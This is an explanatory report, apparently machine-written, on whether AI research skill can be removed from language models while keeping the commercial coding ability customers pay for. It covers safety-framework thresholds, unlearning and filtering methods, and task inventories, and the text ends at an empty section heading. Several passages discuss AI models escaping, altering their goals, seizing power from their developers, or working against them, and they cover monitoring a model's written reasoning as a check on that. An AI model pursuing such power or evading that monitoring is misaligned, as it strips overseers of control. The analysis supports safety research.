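# Overlap between AI research skill and commercial coding ability in language models

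## Why AI research skill is treated as a hazard, and what removing it would mean

A large language model is a program that predicts text, including source code, so it can write software. Commercial coding ability covers the skills customers pay for: fixing bugs, adding features, and reviewing, testing and running code. The companies that build language models also need a great deal of software to build them, and they now give a growing share of that work to the models. AI R&D (research and development) automation means AI systems doing the work of building better AI systems, with people doing less and less of it.

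Developers want models that can automate AI research because this speeds up their work, yet their own safety policies list this ability among those that could lead to a catastrophe. It is closely related to the coding ability they sell, and may be the same skill. If the two are separate, a developer could in principle remove the research skill from a model and keep selling the coding ability. Otherwise, removing it would also make the model worse at customers' coding work.

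### From better models to faster research

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, divide AI research into four stages. Researchers come up with ideas and rank them, then design experiments, which includes writing and debugging code and collecting data. They run the experiments, sometimes across many machines that have to be monitored for failures, and analyse the results. Much of this is research engineering, the practical side of machine learning research, which covers training code, experiments, performance tuning and infrastructure. The rest requires research judgement, which means choosing questions, designing decisive tests, and knowing when to abandon an approach or call a result good enough.

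A model that does some of this work well helps its developer build a more capable model, which then helps find further improvements. Chan and colleagues point out that many copies of an automated researcher could work in parallel and around the clock, as long as there is computing power to run them. The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human help. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, wrote in its June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* that it had not reached that point and that reaching it was not inevitable. It also reported that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025, though the amount of code shipped is a poor measure of research progress.

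AI research skill is treated as a hazard because of what it produces and how quickly, whereas instructions for making a pathogen are dangerous because someone could follow them. Safety is harder to measure than capability, so automation may speed up capability research more than the safeguards it requires. Governments and other institutions already take years to respond to a new technology. Chan and colleagues also describe an "oversight gap" between how much oversight a research process needs and how much it gets. Automation can widen this gap by producing more code and decisions for people to review, while people who no longer do the work lose the detailed knowledge that lets them spot errors. It can also narrow the gap, because AI systems leave detailed logs and can free human researchers to spend more time checking.

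Experts disagree about whether the loop would keep speeding up, partly because of limits on compute. A team that writes code ten times faster still waits for the same machines to run its experiments, so research could speed up much less than programming. *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 workshop held by the Georgetown policy institute CSET, records no consensus on whether progress is more likely to accelerate or plateau. It adds that new data may not settle the question, because the experts start from different assumptions about how AI research works.

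METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining the pace of research at Anthropic. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and that METR tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration. The estimated speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and dropped to 1.4 when it included other companies' models. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The figures make it likely that the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI development has begun at one company. They are much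 weaker evidence about how far it will go, or about research whose results are hard to score.

### The thresholds in company safety frameworks

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework that names the capabilities for which the company would want stronger safeguards. All three include AI research.

Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July 8, 2026, sets a threshold for automated R&D that the company can reach in two ways. The first is to have models "able to fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at no more than about five times the cost. The second is "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which requires the company to "observe or expect" progress at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and twice the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations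 without such help. It must also be plausible that a substantial part of the doubling comes from automation rather than more staff or computing power, so that the trend seems likely to lead to still greater acceleration.

Doubling here means making as much progress in one year as the baseline rate would bring in two. Suppose that in a baseline year developers use 3 times as much compute and make their algorithms 3 times as efficient, for a 9-fold gain in "effective" scale. Two such years would bring a gain of 9 × 9 = 81, so a company at double the rate would see an 81-fold gain in one year. Anthropic distinguishes this from doubling its researchers' productivity, since twice the input need not yield twice the progress. In July, to clear up confusion, it also said the threshold would not be met if progress were steady or slowing, even if progress would have been far slower without AI.

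Whether Anthropic had crossed this threshold was in dispute through the autumn of 2026. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed it. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, read METR's figures as showing that the threshold had been crossed. On November 10, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the filing, in which the company bases the decision on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it has observed in current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had published its safety documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, which tentatively judged that this model had not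 met the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the filing concerns a trend rather than a single model.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels for what it calls AI self-improvement. A model reaches High if it helps about as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant. It reaches Critical if it can carry out AI research fully on its own. One sign of that would be a "superhuman research-scientist" agent, and another would be a full generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. OpenAI commits to not deploying a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks, and at Critical it also requires safeguards during development. The framework dates from April 2025, and OpenAI (2026) still describes it as the foundation of its approach. According to a critical forum post of May 2026,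 *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, OpenAI has given no criterion for distinguishing a superhuman research scientist from today's narrower superhuman performance.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* defines a "Critical Capability Level" as "the minimal set of capabilities a model must possess" to cause severe harm by some foreseeable path. In the September 2025 version, one level for machine learning research covers AI that has sped up AI progress substantially beyond historical rates. Another covers AI that can do all the work of any Google team that works on improving AI, at comparable cost. The April 2026 revision kept critical levels for machine learning research.

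These definitions give little guidance on how to remove the dangerous part of a model, because they describe outcomes, such as a doubled pace or a replaced workforce, and don't list the skills that produce them. Under Anthropic's wording, "research and/or engineering", engineering alone could account for the acceleration, and engineering is the part of AI research that most resembles what customers buy. Google DeepMind (2025) notes that "large-scale internal deployments can also pose risk". If a company removed research skill from the model it sells and kept an intact copy for its own laboratory, it would limit what customers, rivals and thieves could do with the product, but its own feedback loop would continue.

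### What weights hold, and three ways to change it

A model's weights are the numbers, many billions of them in the largest models, that determine how it predicts what comes next in a text. In training, the developer's software shows the model a passage, measures how wrong its prediction was, and calculates the gradient, which gives the direction to adjust every weight to make the error smaller. After trillions of words, the weights hold grammar, facts, programming languages and habits of problem-solving. A single skill draws on a great many weights, each of which is also used in many other kinds of prediction. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) gives this entanglement as the reason the side effects of removing a skill are so hard to predict.

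A removal target is a body of knowledge or skill that a developer could remove from a model's weights to lower a risk, with acceptable downsides. To remove it, engineers need a forget set, which is data representing what the model should lose, and a retain set, which is data representing what it should keep. Any wanted ability lost along with the target is called collateral damage.

Data filtering removes material about the target skill before training. The developer finds this material by keyword or with a small classifier model and trains on the rest. The model never sees the material, which is an advantage over trying to suppress it later. But the developer has to pay for a new training run to test each choice of filter, and the filter will make mistakes. A tutorial on training neural networks also teaches Python, so dropping it removes some ordinary programming knowledge, while keeping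 it lets the model learn how to train neural networks. Even a perfect filter leaves related material from which a capable model may work out what is missing.

Unlearning changes a finished model's weights until it loses the target. The most direct technique is gradient ascent, which reverses training by moving the weights in the direction that increases error on the forget set. Engineers usually train on the retain set at the same time to preserve other abilities. Barez and colleagues consider unlearning most workable for privacy, where the target is an identifiable piece of data, such as one person's details. A capability is harder to remove because a model can rebuild it by recombining the harmless knowledge it keeps. They also cite a series of studies in which a small amount of further training restored the lost knowledge. This effect, called relearning, suggests that unlearning often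 hides an ability without destroying it. AI research skill is one of the hard cases because it consists of capabilities and includes few isolated facts to delete.

Gradient routing is applied during training. The developer labels some of the training data as belonging to the target skill and reserves a region of the network for it. Training on labelled passages updates only that region. After training, the developer can delete the region and sell the remaining model, or keep the whole network for trusted users. How well this works depends on the labels and on how much of the skill stays in that region. If ordinary programming and AI research rely on the same underlying ability, the model will also learn that ability from unlabelled code, and deleting the region will not remove it.

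### Four tests for a removal target

Removing a skill makes sense only if a developer can identify it in training data, it is necessary for AI research, paying software customers don't need it, and it would be hard to restore or replace.

All three methods begin by sorting documents, so they depend on being able to identify the relevant ones. Material about splitting one training run across thousands of chips has its own vocabulary, so a classifier could probably find most of it. The patience to track down an obscure bug is also useful in research, but nearly every software project involves it, so no forget set could isolate it.

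Removing a skill hinders AI research only if the research depends on it, and it is easy to remove something that makes no difference. A model might fail every exam question about a training technique and still run experiments as fast as before, if it seldom used the technique or could manage without it. Slower or worse research is better evidence that the removal mattered than wrong answers about research, which are only a rough proxy.

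Removing AI research skill from a model would affect some customers more than others. A firm that sells accounting software will hardly notice if its coding assistant knows nothing about designing AI chips. But some customers train their own models, and many more connect models to their products, then evaluate and tune them. The cost to the developer depends on how many of these customers the removal affects and how much they pay.

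Restoring a removed skill means training the model again, which takes data, computing time and expertise. Replacing the skill can take even less, because the weights don't have to change. A user can paste a textbook chapter into the prompt, give the model a web search tool, or hand the missing step to a different model or a human specialist. Facts are especially easy to supply this way. Removal also faces a stricter test in a model whose weights anyone can download than in one that customers reach only through the developer's servers, where the developer controls any further training.

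### Selectivity

The first three tests yield to measurement more readily if a single figure compares what a removal takes from research with what it takes from commercial coding. Selectivity is the proportional fall in the unwanted ability divided by the proportional fall in the wanted one. Let R₀ and R₁ be a model's research scores before and after the removal, and C₀ and C₁ its coding scores. Then:

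selectivity = [(R₀ − R₁) / R₀] ÷ [(C₀ − C₁) / C₀]

If a removal lowers the research score from 0.80 to 0.40 and the coding score from 0.80 to 0.76, research falls by 50% and coding by 5%, so selectivity is 50 / 5 = 10. If coding instead fell to 0.48, a drop of 40%, selectivity would be 50 / 40 = 1.25. A value of 1 would mean that the removal had harmed both abilities in equal proportion, which a developer could achieve by selling a weaker model.

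Even in the favourable case, customers with a choice of suppliers may well notice the drop in coding ability. If the coding score is the share of tasks a model completes, a fall from 0.80 to 0.76 means 24 failures in every hundred tasks instead of 20. In the unfavourable case, the model fails 52 in every hundred.

The ratio can also mislead. A removal that took 1% off research and 0.1% off coding would also score 10 but would protect nobody, so any report of the ratio must include the size of the research loss. When the coding loss is small, a slight measurement error can change the ratio greatly. In the favourable case, a true coding score anywhere between 0.74 and 0.78 would mean a selectivity of anything from about 7 to 20. A research benchmark that mostly rewards ordinary programming will also distort the ratio, making the two abilities look inseparable whether or not research judgement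 is separable from coding.

A score taken straight after the removal also doesn't show how hard it is to restore the skill. Suppose that in the favourable case an outsider gives the model a few more hours of training, and its research score climbs back to 0.76 while its coding score stays the same. Both scores are now 5% below where they started, and the selectivity has fallen from 10 to 1.

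## Arguments about which capabilities can be separated inside a model

A removal can have a selectivity well above 1 only if AI research depends on something that ordinary software work does not use, and a developer can remove it without disturbing the rest of the model. Researchers have debated such removals mostly for dangerous biology. Much of their reasoning also applies to AI research, but some does not, mainly because AI research is done on computers, which a coding model already knows how to operate.

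### Facts and skills

In a December 2023 post, the AI safety researcher Stephen Casper divided what a developer might want to remove from a model into facts, tendencies and skills. A fact links one specific thing to another, as in "the Eiffel Tower is in Paris". A tendency is a type of behaviour, such as dishonesty. A skill is proficiency at a procedure, such as writing a certain kind of code. Casper added skills after Thomas Kwa commented that GPT-4's coding knowledge does not reduce to a list of facts, though Kwa thought removing it might still be possible. Casper knew of plenty of research on editing facts and tendencies, but little on editing skills.

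Details of how laboratories handle dangerous pathogens appear in only a small number of specialised documents, and hardly anyone outside the field needs them. They are also hard to work out from general principles, because they record how particular experiments turned out. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered such material out of a model's training data and found that the model stayed ignorant of it even under considerable further training. They suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small share of the training documents, but works badly for tendencies such as toxic language, which a model can show without precise knowledge.

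Reasoning seems to draw on the training data differently from factual recall. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) gave two Cohere models 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical problems each. They then estimated how much each of 5 million training documents had raised or lowered the probability of the model's answers. Retraining the model without each document in turn would have been exact but impractical, so they approximated the effect from gradients. For the factual questions, a document containing the answer was among the 500 most influential in 55% of cases for the smaller model and 30% for the larger. For the mathematical problems, the figures were 7.4% and zero.

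For the mathematics problems, the models drew on documents that showed a method. Texts explaining how to calculate the slope of a line, in equations or in code, were among the 100 most influential documents for 16 of 20 slope problems in the smaller model and for all 20 in the larger. Code was also much more common among the influential documents than in the training data as a whole. If models learn debugging and experimental design in the same way, those skills are not confined to a small set of documents, and a filter strict enough to remove them would also remove much of what teaches a model to program.

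The evidence is limited to school mathematics and a small sample of the training data. It also gives some support to the view that capabilities can be separated. A document that helped with one slope problem usually helped with the other slope problems, but mostly had no similar effect on problems of a different type. So a skill may be spread over many documents and still be distinct from other skills. Evidence from school mathematics cannot settle whether research skills are distinct from programming in this way.

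Fabien Roger, another AI safety researcher, thinks developers could remove skills in much the same way as facts. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* (Roger, 2024) points out that a model cannot write Python without knowing Python's syntax, and cannot write a recursive function, one that calls itself, without having learned certain patterns. Removing the syntax or the patterns also removes the skill. This is a fair reply to the claim that skills cannot be removed even in principle. But customers who pay for coding help need a model that knows Python syntax. To use Roger's method on AI research, a developer would have to find information that research needs and commercial coding does not.

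The information would also have to be fairly rare in the training data. Ai2, a research institute that publishes its Olmo models and their training data, describes a study by Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach that found that the more often a fact appears in the training data, the harder it is to erase. The basics of programming and statistics appear constantly, so a developer would struggle to remove them even if it were willing to lose them. The settings that keep a very large training run stable probably appear in far fewer places, which would make them easier to remove.

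### The composition argument

Barez and colleagues argue that a model can rebuild a lost capability because capabilities, unlike most knowledge, are not stored in one place. A capability emerges when a model combines many pieces of knowledge, sometimes from different fields. For example, a model that has lost its knowledge of particular security attacks might reconstruct them from basic programming concepts.

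AI research looks like a clear case of this. Suppose a model has to find out whether a new schedule for adjusting the size of training steps makes a small language model learn faster. It writes a program, runs the old and new schedules several times each from different random starting points, and fixes any bugs that cause crashes. It then checks whether the difference between the schedules is larger than the variation between runs, and decides whether the result justifies a bigger experiment. If the developer had removed every text about neural networks from the model's training data, the model would have no particular reason to try this schedule and no idea what result to expect. It would still have the programming, statistics, debugging and planning skills that most of the work requires.

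Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, explain the problem using axioms, the smallest units of knowledge, and theorems, which a model can build from them. Their toy example has six axioms: ear, eye, tail, big, striped and gallops. An animal with ears, eyes and a tail is a cat. A cat that is big and striped is a tiger, and anything big and striped that gallops is a zebra. A developer who doesn't want a model to reason about tigers can delete the concept, but a user can define it again from the remaining axioms. Deleting "striped" would prevent that, but it would also remove the model's ability to reason about zebras.

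Commercial software often requires skills that AI research also uses. For example, an online shop that shows two versions of a page to different visitors, and tests whether the difference in sales is more than chance, uses the same statistics as a researcher comparing two training methods. A developer could not remove a model's ability to do these statistics for the researcher and keep it for the shop.

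If the composition argument held without exception, however, filtering would also have failed in biology, where O'Brien and colleagues had some success. Filtering did not lower their models' scores on general tests, but the models did not reconstruct the missing knowledge from their general abilities. Reasoning is a poor substitute for experimental results, and some of the knowledge used in AI research also comes from experiments. For example, nobody can deduce which undocumented quirk of a chip will slow a program down, or at what setting a very large training run will fail.

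Recovering a lost result in virology takes a laboratory and people to work in it, whereas a coding agent can often recover a lost result in machine learning by running a program. The agent needs the right hardware, which is cheap for small experiments, so a gap in the model's knowledge may last only a few hours. A gap could last much longer if filling it takes experiments on thousands of chips, because those are expensive. The composition argument is therefore weakest for knowledge that only large experiments can supply.

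Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, accept that a model may be able to reassemble what a developer has removed, and that nobody can absolutely guarantee it won't. They still consider removal worthwhile, because making an ability harder to reach protects against the many attackers with limited resources. This argument is convincing where one person with little equipment could do great harm. It is less convincing for AI research, since speeding up the development of the most capable models takes a great deal of computing power, and an organisation that has it can probably also pay to restore a missing skill. Making the skill harder to reach would do more against a model that was itself working against its developer, because that model might have no opportunity to retrain itself.

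### Supplying the missing knowledge at run time

A model can also use knowledge that has never been in its weights. In-context learning is the ability to carry out a task from instructions, examples or reference material in the prompt, without any change to the weights. Shumailov and colleagues call it "ununlearning" when someone uses this ability to bring back removed knowledge. Let M be the original model, M′ the model after the removal, and X a set of questions about the removed subject. Ununlearning succeeds when

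M(X) ≈ M′(prompt + X)

With a suitable prompt, the altered model answers about as well as the original did without one. A better removal method would not help, because at best it would produce the equivalent of a model that never saw the material, and such a model can still read it in the prompt. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also have to filter the model's inputs and outputs.

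O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions, each based on the abstract of a biology paper. Their filtered models did well when the abstract came with the question. The researchers suggest that a developer who keeps a model's weights private could leave hazardous knowledge out of them and give trusted users access to a database that contains it.

Such an arrangement would be much harder to run for AI research. Many of the field's methods are public, in papers, manuals and open-source code, and coding agents routinely read manuals and unfamiliar code. Filtering virology papers out of coding sessions would bother almost nobody, whereas filtering out the manual for a machine learning library would stop customers from using the library.

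The biology test shows only so much, however, because the researchers gave each model the right abstract and had asked for questions that a non-expert would find trivial with it. The models did not have to find the relevant paper among thousands, or detect that its method would not suit the problem. A model without knowledge of neural networks might not search for the right things. Some knowledge is also not public, such as a company's notes on why its training runs failed, so an outsider could not give it to the model.

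Run-time replacement is a strong objection to removing facts, because a single fact is comparatively easy to remove but also easy to supply again in a prompt. It is a weaker objection to removing skills, which would be hard to supply that way. The composition argument applies more strongly to skills than to facts, since skills are hard to remove. The most promising target would fall between the two: a large body of detailed know-how that is too scattered to fit in a prompt and too specialised for a model to learn from ordinary code.

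### Arguments for removal

Casper bases the case for removal on the principle that a model used where the stakes are high should know only what its intended use requires. Developers can aim for this passively, by making the model incapable of anything outside an approved list of tasks, or actively, by removing particular abilities. They can test only for dangers that someone has thought of, but a model that lacks an ability cannot misuse it in any circumstances, so this approach also covers failures that nobody has foreseen.

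Casper's examples of what to remove include virology, nuclear physics and some coding skills. Kwa's comment introduced self-improvement to the discussion, listing it with a model's abilities to escape and to alter its own goals. Kwa gave the highest priority to removals that would limit the damage an advanced AI could do, and called it an open question which removals would matter and which were feasible.

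The principle is easiest to apply to a product with a narrow purpose. A coding assistant is meant for almost any kind of software, including customers' own machine learning, so a list of approved tasks would still include most AI research. Casper also acknowledges that a model trained on very restricted data may not be capable enough to be useful, and that models can probably learn harmful abilities from data that looks harmless. Casper further requires that a restricted model do poorly at new work in the forbidden field even with the relevant papers in its prompt. This is reasonable in virology, but in machine learning it would produce a coding assistant that could not learn an unfamiliar library from its manual, a limitation customers would notice immediately.

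Roger more specifically wants to make it harder for a model with its own goals to seize power from the people who run it. Roger would remove two kinds of information. The first is very hard to rediscover, such as virology and most facts about the model's own situation, including who runs the company that built it. The second is information a model could probably work out given time, such as known types of software flaw, persuasion techniques, and ways an AI could gain power. Roger thinks removing the second kind still helps if the developer monitors the reasoning the model writes out before it acts, because the model would have to rediscover the information there.

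Roger's list does not include machine learning, and the reasoning about monitoring fits it poorly. A coding agent that began to work out the principles of virology would stand out in a log, but one that worked out a better way to train a neural network might just be doing what the customer asked. Roger names two things that removal cannot prevent, and both matter here. The first is the use of permitted knowledge for a forbidden purpose. A bank that trains a fraud detector and a company that trains a rival to the best language models need much of the same knowledge, so removing it would affect both. The second is the model rediscovering removed information or being given it in the prompt. Roger expects this second problem to grow as models become more capable, and does not expect removal to work against a superintelligent one.

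Removing knowledge from a model may also hinder safety work. Roger makes exceptions for models that study how AI systems might deceive people or that defend against cyberattacks, since they need the information that other models should lose. Barez and colleagues warn that a model without a detailed understanding of security flaws may fail to avoid them in new situations. A model without knowledge of machine learning would probably be less useful for testing and monitoring other AI systems, so a developer would have to keep and guard an intact version for that work.

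Another argument for removing expert knowledge from a model is that such knowledge is scarce, so anyone who wants to put it back must first obtain it. O'Brien and colleagues think that getting good training data could be the main obstacle to restoring hazardous biology knowledge, since a person who can run a hundred steps of further training can usually run thousands more. They took their biology material from WMDP, an expert-made collection of datasets and tests that they say cost over $200,000 in total. That biology material covers only fairly harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge.

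Neither part of this carries over easily to AI research. The sum is small beside the cost of the computing power needed to build a leading model, and machine learning experts publish much of their best work openly. The argument is much stronger for know-how that exists mainly inside a few companies, because anyone who wanted to restore it would have to hire the people who have it, steal their records, or repeat their experiments at full scale.

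### Five candidates for removal

These arguments suggest five candidates for skills that might separate AI research from commercial coding, ordered roughly from the most specialised to the most general. The same four tests apply to each: whether a developer can identify the skill in training data, whether AI research needs it, whether paying customers can do without it, and whether it is hard to restore or replace.

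1. Know-how for large-scale training systems and accelerator kernels comes closest to the detailed, specialised knowledge that the arguments favour as a target. An accelerator is a chip designed for the arithmetic of neural networks, and a kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on it, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. The subject has a vocabulary of its own, and few customers write kernels or train models on thousands of chips. The main doubt is whether the skill would stay lost. A model that was good at making other programs run fast might relearn kernel writing from the chip's manual, by timing one attempt after another. It would have more trouble relearning how to keep a very large training run going, because it would need a very large training run to practise on.

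2. The machine learning literature and recent techniques consist largely of facts, such as which methods exist, how they work and what happened when someone tried them. A classifier could find the papers easily, and most commercial programming would survive without them. Replacement is again the weak point, and here it takes even less effort, since a user only has to supply the paper. Removal would achieve something only if having read thousands of papers gives a model an advantage that looking up a few of them does not.

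3. Machine learning code in general includes the programs that prepare data, define a neural network, train it and measure the results. AI research plainly needs such code, and a developer could find much of it by looking for the standard libraries that it uses. Whether customers can do without it is much less certain. Banks, retailers and hospitals train models of their own, and many ordinary applications now contain some machine learning. The damage might also spread beyond these customers, given how much code contributed to mathematical reasoning in the models that Ruis and colleagues studied.

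4. Research judgement may be what most distinguishes a good researcher from a good programmer, and a model without it could run experiments all day and learn little from them. The difficulty comes at the very start, with identifying it in the training data. Judgement has no vocabulary or file type for a classifier to look for. Published papers usually present the experiment that worked and leave out the reasons for abandoning the others. Traces of judgement also turn up in accounts of medical diagnosis, engineering failures and business decisions, and a forget set that included all of these would take away far more than AI research.

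5. The ability to work unattended for long periods means carrying on with a task for hours or days, keeping track of what is done, and recovering from mistakes without help. It resembles a tendency as much as a skill, and a model probably acquires much of it from practice on long tasks late in training, so a developer might limit it by leaving out that practice. AI R&D automation depends on it, because a model that needs a person's help every few minutes cannot take over that person's job. But customers who hand a whole programming task to an agent are paying for the same thing, which makes the test of whether they can do without it the hardest one for this candidate to pass.

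## Task inventories: AI research work beside paid software work

Each of the five candidates rests on an assumption about what AI researchers do that paying software customers do not. One way to check these assumptions is to list the tasks in both kinds of work and see which appear on only one list. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, has listed the tasks in AI research, and Anthropic has published detailed figures on what people do with its coding agent.

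### Epoch AI's inventory of AI research

Economists who study automation usually divide jobs into tasks. For the United States, they often take the tasks from O\*NET, a database that describes about 1,000 jobs. Its closest match to an AI researcher is "Computer and Information Research Scientists". The first task listed for that job, "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", could also describe most jobs in software.

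*Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (Epoch AI, 2026) proposes a finer list, which three Epoch researchers compiled from earlier literature and brainstorming. Its more than sixty tasks fall into six categories: deciding what to work on, designing ideas and specifications, building code and datasets, running things, analysing results, and communicating them. "Running" includes monitoring training and evaluation runs, keeping large clusters of machines working, and keeping a public model fast and available. Any company with a large website employs people to do work like the last two.

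The researchers split a task if AI might take over its parts at very different times. They divided tasks more finely where the work needs some "taste", such as deciding whether to scale up a particular training recipe, because people disagree about how well AI will do there. They then rated each task from 0 to 5 by how much they thought current AI automates it. At 0, AI adds nothing; at 1, it is occasionally handy; at 2, it speeds up parts of the task; at 3, it does large pieces under close direction; at 4, it completes most of the task from a general request while a person supervises; and at 5, it needs little or no human involvement. The researchers call these ratings quite subjective, and they did not test any model on the tasks.

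Anthropic has since applied the scale to its own work. According to the Chinese technology news site IT之家 (*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, 2026), the company took about 15,000 tasks from internal records, Slack messages and other documents of July 2026. It sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail, and Claude rated how far AI had taken over each. By August, Claude was leading about 26% of the work and doing none of it fully autonomously. A single percentage does not show which tasks AI leads, and Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) warn in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* that it can also hide a line of research in which AI already leads every task, if people stay involved in most other work.

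Ratings from a smaller project show more clearly which tasks score high and low. For *ZGCM-1* (2026), the ZGCM Team trained a language model of about 7 billion parameters from scratch, with AI agents helping throughout. Nine of the main contributors then rated how independently the agents had worked. Experimentation, monitoring and deployment scored higher, while the design of the network and its learning algorithm depended more on people. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) fits this pattern. It sorted the output of the company's researchers' coding agents by Epoch AI's categories and found that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of it.

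AI seems to do the most in the parts of AI research that most resemble running ordinary software. A shared skill would explain this, but so would the way developers train models. A computer can easily check whether a program runs or a job keeps running, so a model can practise on thousands of such tasks. Finding out whether a new network design is better may take months, so models probably get less practice at that.

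### Eight researchers' forecasts in 2024

Researchers expected this order before agents could do much of the work. For *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed eight people for an hour each on behalf of Epoch AI. All had published at leading machine learning conferences or had similar experience. Owen found them through their papers, existing contacts and referrals. Four had worked on large language models at frontier companies or on leading open models. The others studied improvements to trained models, new architectures and algorithms, or interpretability (the study of what happens inside a network).

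All eight expected AI to mainly take over implementation tasks, such as coding and debugging, in the following five years. They described this work as very time-consuming, so even partial help would save a lot of time. Six stressed the importance of planning and forming hypotheses, but their descriptions suggested that these took relatively little time.

The interviewed researchers also thought that coming up with ideas would be harder for AI. Choosing a direction or interpreting a surprising result takes deep reasoning about situations unlike those in the training data. Goals are often vague, as when a researcher tells an agent to raise a model's score from 75% to 80% without saying how. A participant in Owen's shorter account, *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (2024), described a further problem caused by unreliability. A bug fix is relatively easy to verify, but if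 an agent tries a new method and reports failure, the researcher cannot tell whether the method is bad or the agent made a mistake.

Owen put writing prototype code, debugging and monitoring training runs among the tasks that AI could take over more easily. Participants' answers left it unclear whether the same was true of performance engineering and of organising distributed training, in which many machines train one model together. One reason was that much of the necessary knowledge is missing from the training data. One participant spent much of their time on problems in large computing clusters, which research papers seldom mention. Another had to work out how a chip's hardware was arranged in order to write faster code for it.

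This complicates the case for removing know-how about large training systems, because a filter cannot remove what nobody has written down. A model that does acquire such knowledge probably gets it from a company's internal records or from practice on the company's machines. The company controls both, so it could withhold them without searching the whole internet for relevant documents.

One participant doubted that researchers would gain much from handing over implementation. In new work, they argued, writing the code yourself makes you notice every decision, and you need to remember those decisions when something goes wrong later. If so, research judgement comes partly from programming. Models may acquire it differently from people, but the objection weakens the assumption that judgement and coding are separate skills.

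The forecasts about speed were mostly too cautious. Only two of the eight expected agents to implement code and experiments from a plain-language description within five years. In September 2026, about two years later, OpenAI reported a system that could carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The forecast about order has held up better, since people at OpenAI still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

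### What coding customers use agents for

Software engineering dominates the use of AI agents, according to an Anthropic study described in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. *Software Engineering LLMs* (Ebrahimi, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by Robbes and colleagues that 22 to 29% of 128,018 GitHub projects had adopted coding agents.

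Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model classified each session as one of nine kinds of work. Writing new code made up 25% of sessions, fixing broken code 26%, and testing code and directing other agents together 5%. Operating software, which includes deploying it, running data pipelines and monitoring systems, made up 17%. Planning changes and exploring existing systems together made up 14%, and analyzing data and writing prose documents together made up 13%.

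Over those seven months, the share of sessions spent fixing code fell from 33% to 19%, while the share spent operating software rose from 14% to 21%. The combined share for data analysis and writing roughly doubled, to about 20%. These growing uses resemble the running, analysing and communicating tasks on Epoch AI's list. The division of labour is similar too, with customers making about 70% of the decisions about what to do and Claude making about 80% of the decisions about how to do it.

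Each of Epoch AI's categories has a near neighbour among the things people do with Claude Code, at least by description:

| AI research category | Nearest use of Claude Code | Part with no close counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Decide what to pursue and where to put resources | Planning a change before making it | Dividing a laboratory's computing power between research projects |
| Design ideas and specifications | Planning a change, exploring an existing system | Inventing training methods and network designs |
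| Build code and datasets | Writing, fixing and testing code | Assembling trillions of words of training text |
| Run training, evaluations, hardware and services | Deploying software, running pipelines, monitoring systems | Keeping a very large training run going |
| Analyse experiments and models | Analysing data | Working out why a network learned one thing and not another |
| Communicate findings and decisions | Writing documents and presentations | Very little |

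Anthropic's classification has no category for machine learning, so the figures cannot show how much paid use is machine learning engineering. Fine-tuning a model (training it a little further on chosen data) might be counted as writing code. Keeping a model running would be counted as operating software, and comparing two versions would be counted as data analysis.

The figures also count sessions rather than revenue. A firm that runs agents overnight may pay more than hundreds of occasional users, and Anthropic excluded non-interactive use, which it describes as a substantial share of activity.

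### Machine learning as everyday engineering

Individual cases show that machine learning engineering happens well outside the best-known AI laboratories. Ebrahimi and colleagues describe a large technology company that maintains a 92-billion-parameter coding model for more than 100,000 of its developers. Between scheduled rounds of training, its teams prepare new datasets, fine-tune a copy of the model on them, and check for gains and losses before proposing the datasets for the next round. This is routine maintenance of an in-house tool, but it is also small-scale AI research, with a hypothesis, an experiment and a decision. The company is not a typical customer because it pretrained the model itself, but a firm adapting a downloaded model would go through many of the same steps.

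Engineers also use coding agents for model serving, or running a model so that people can send it requests. LMSYS (2026), an organisation that works on model-serving software, describes a 38-task project to serve the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The tasks were of seven types, and each could be checked separately. Over four months, one engineer went from having at most two tasks in progress at once to nine. Google Cloud offers its customers guidance on serving models from several regions and on handling faulty GPUs during training.

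### Three skills taken apart

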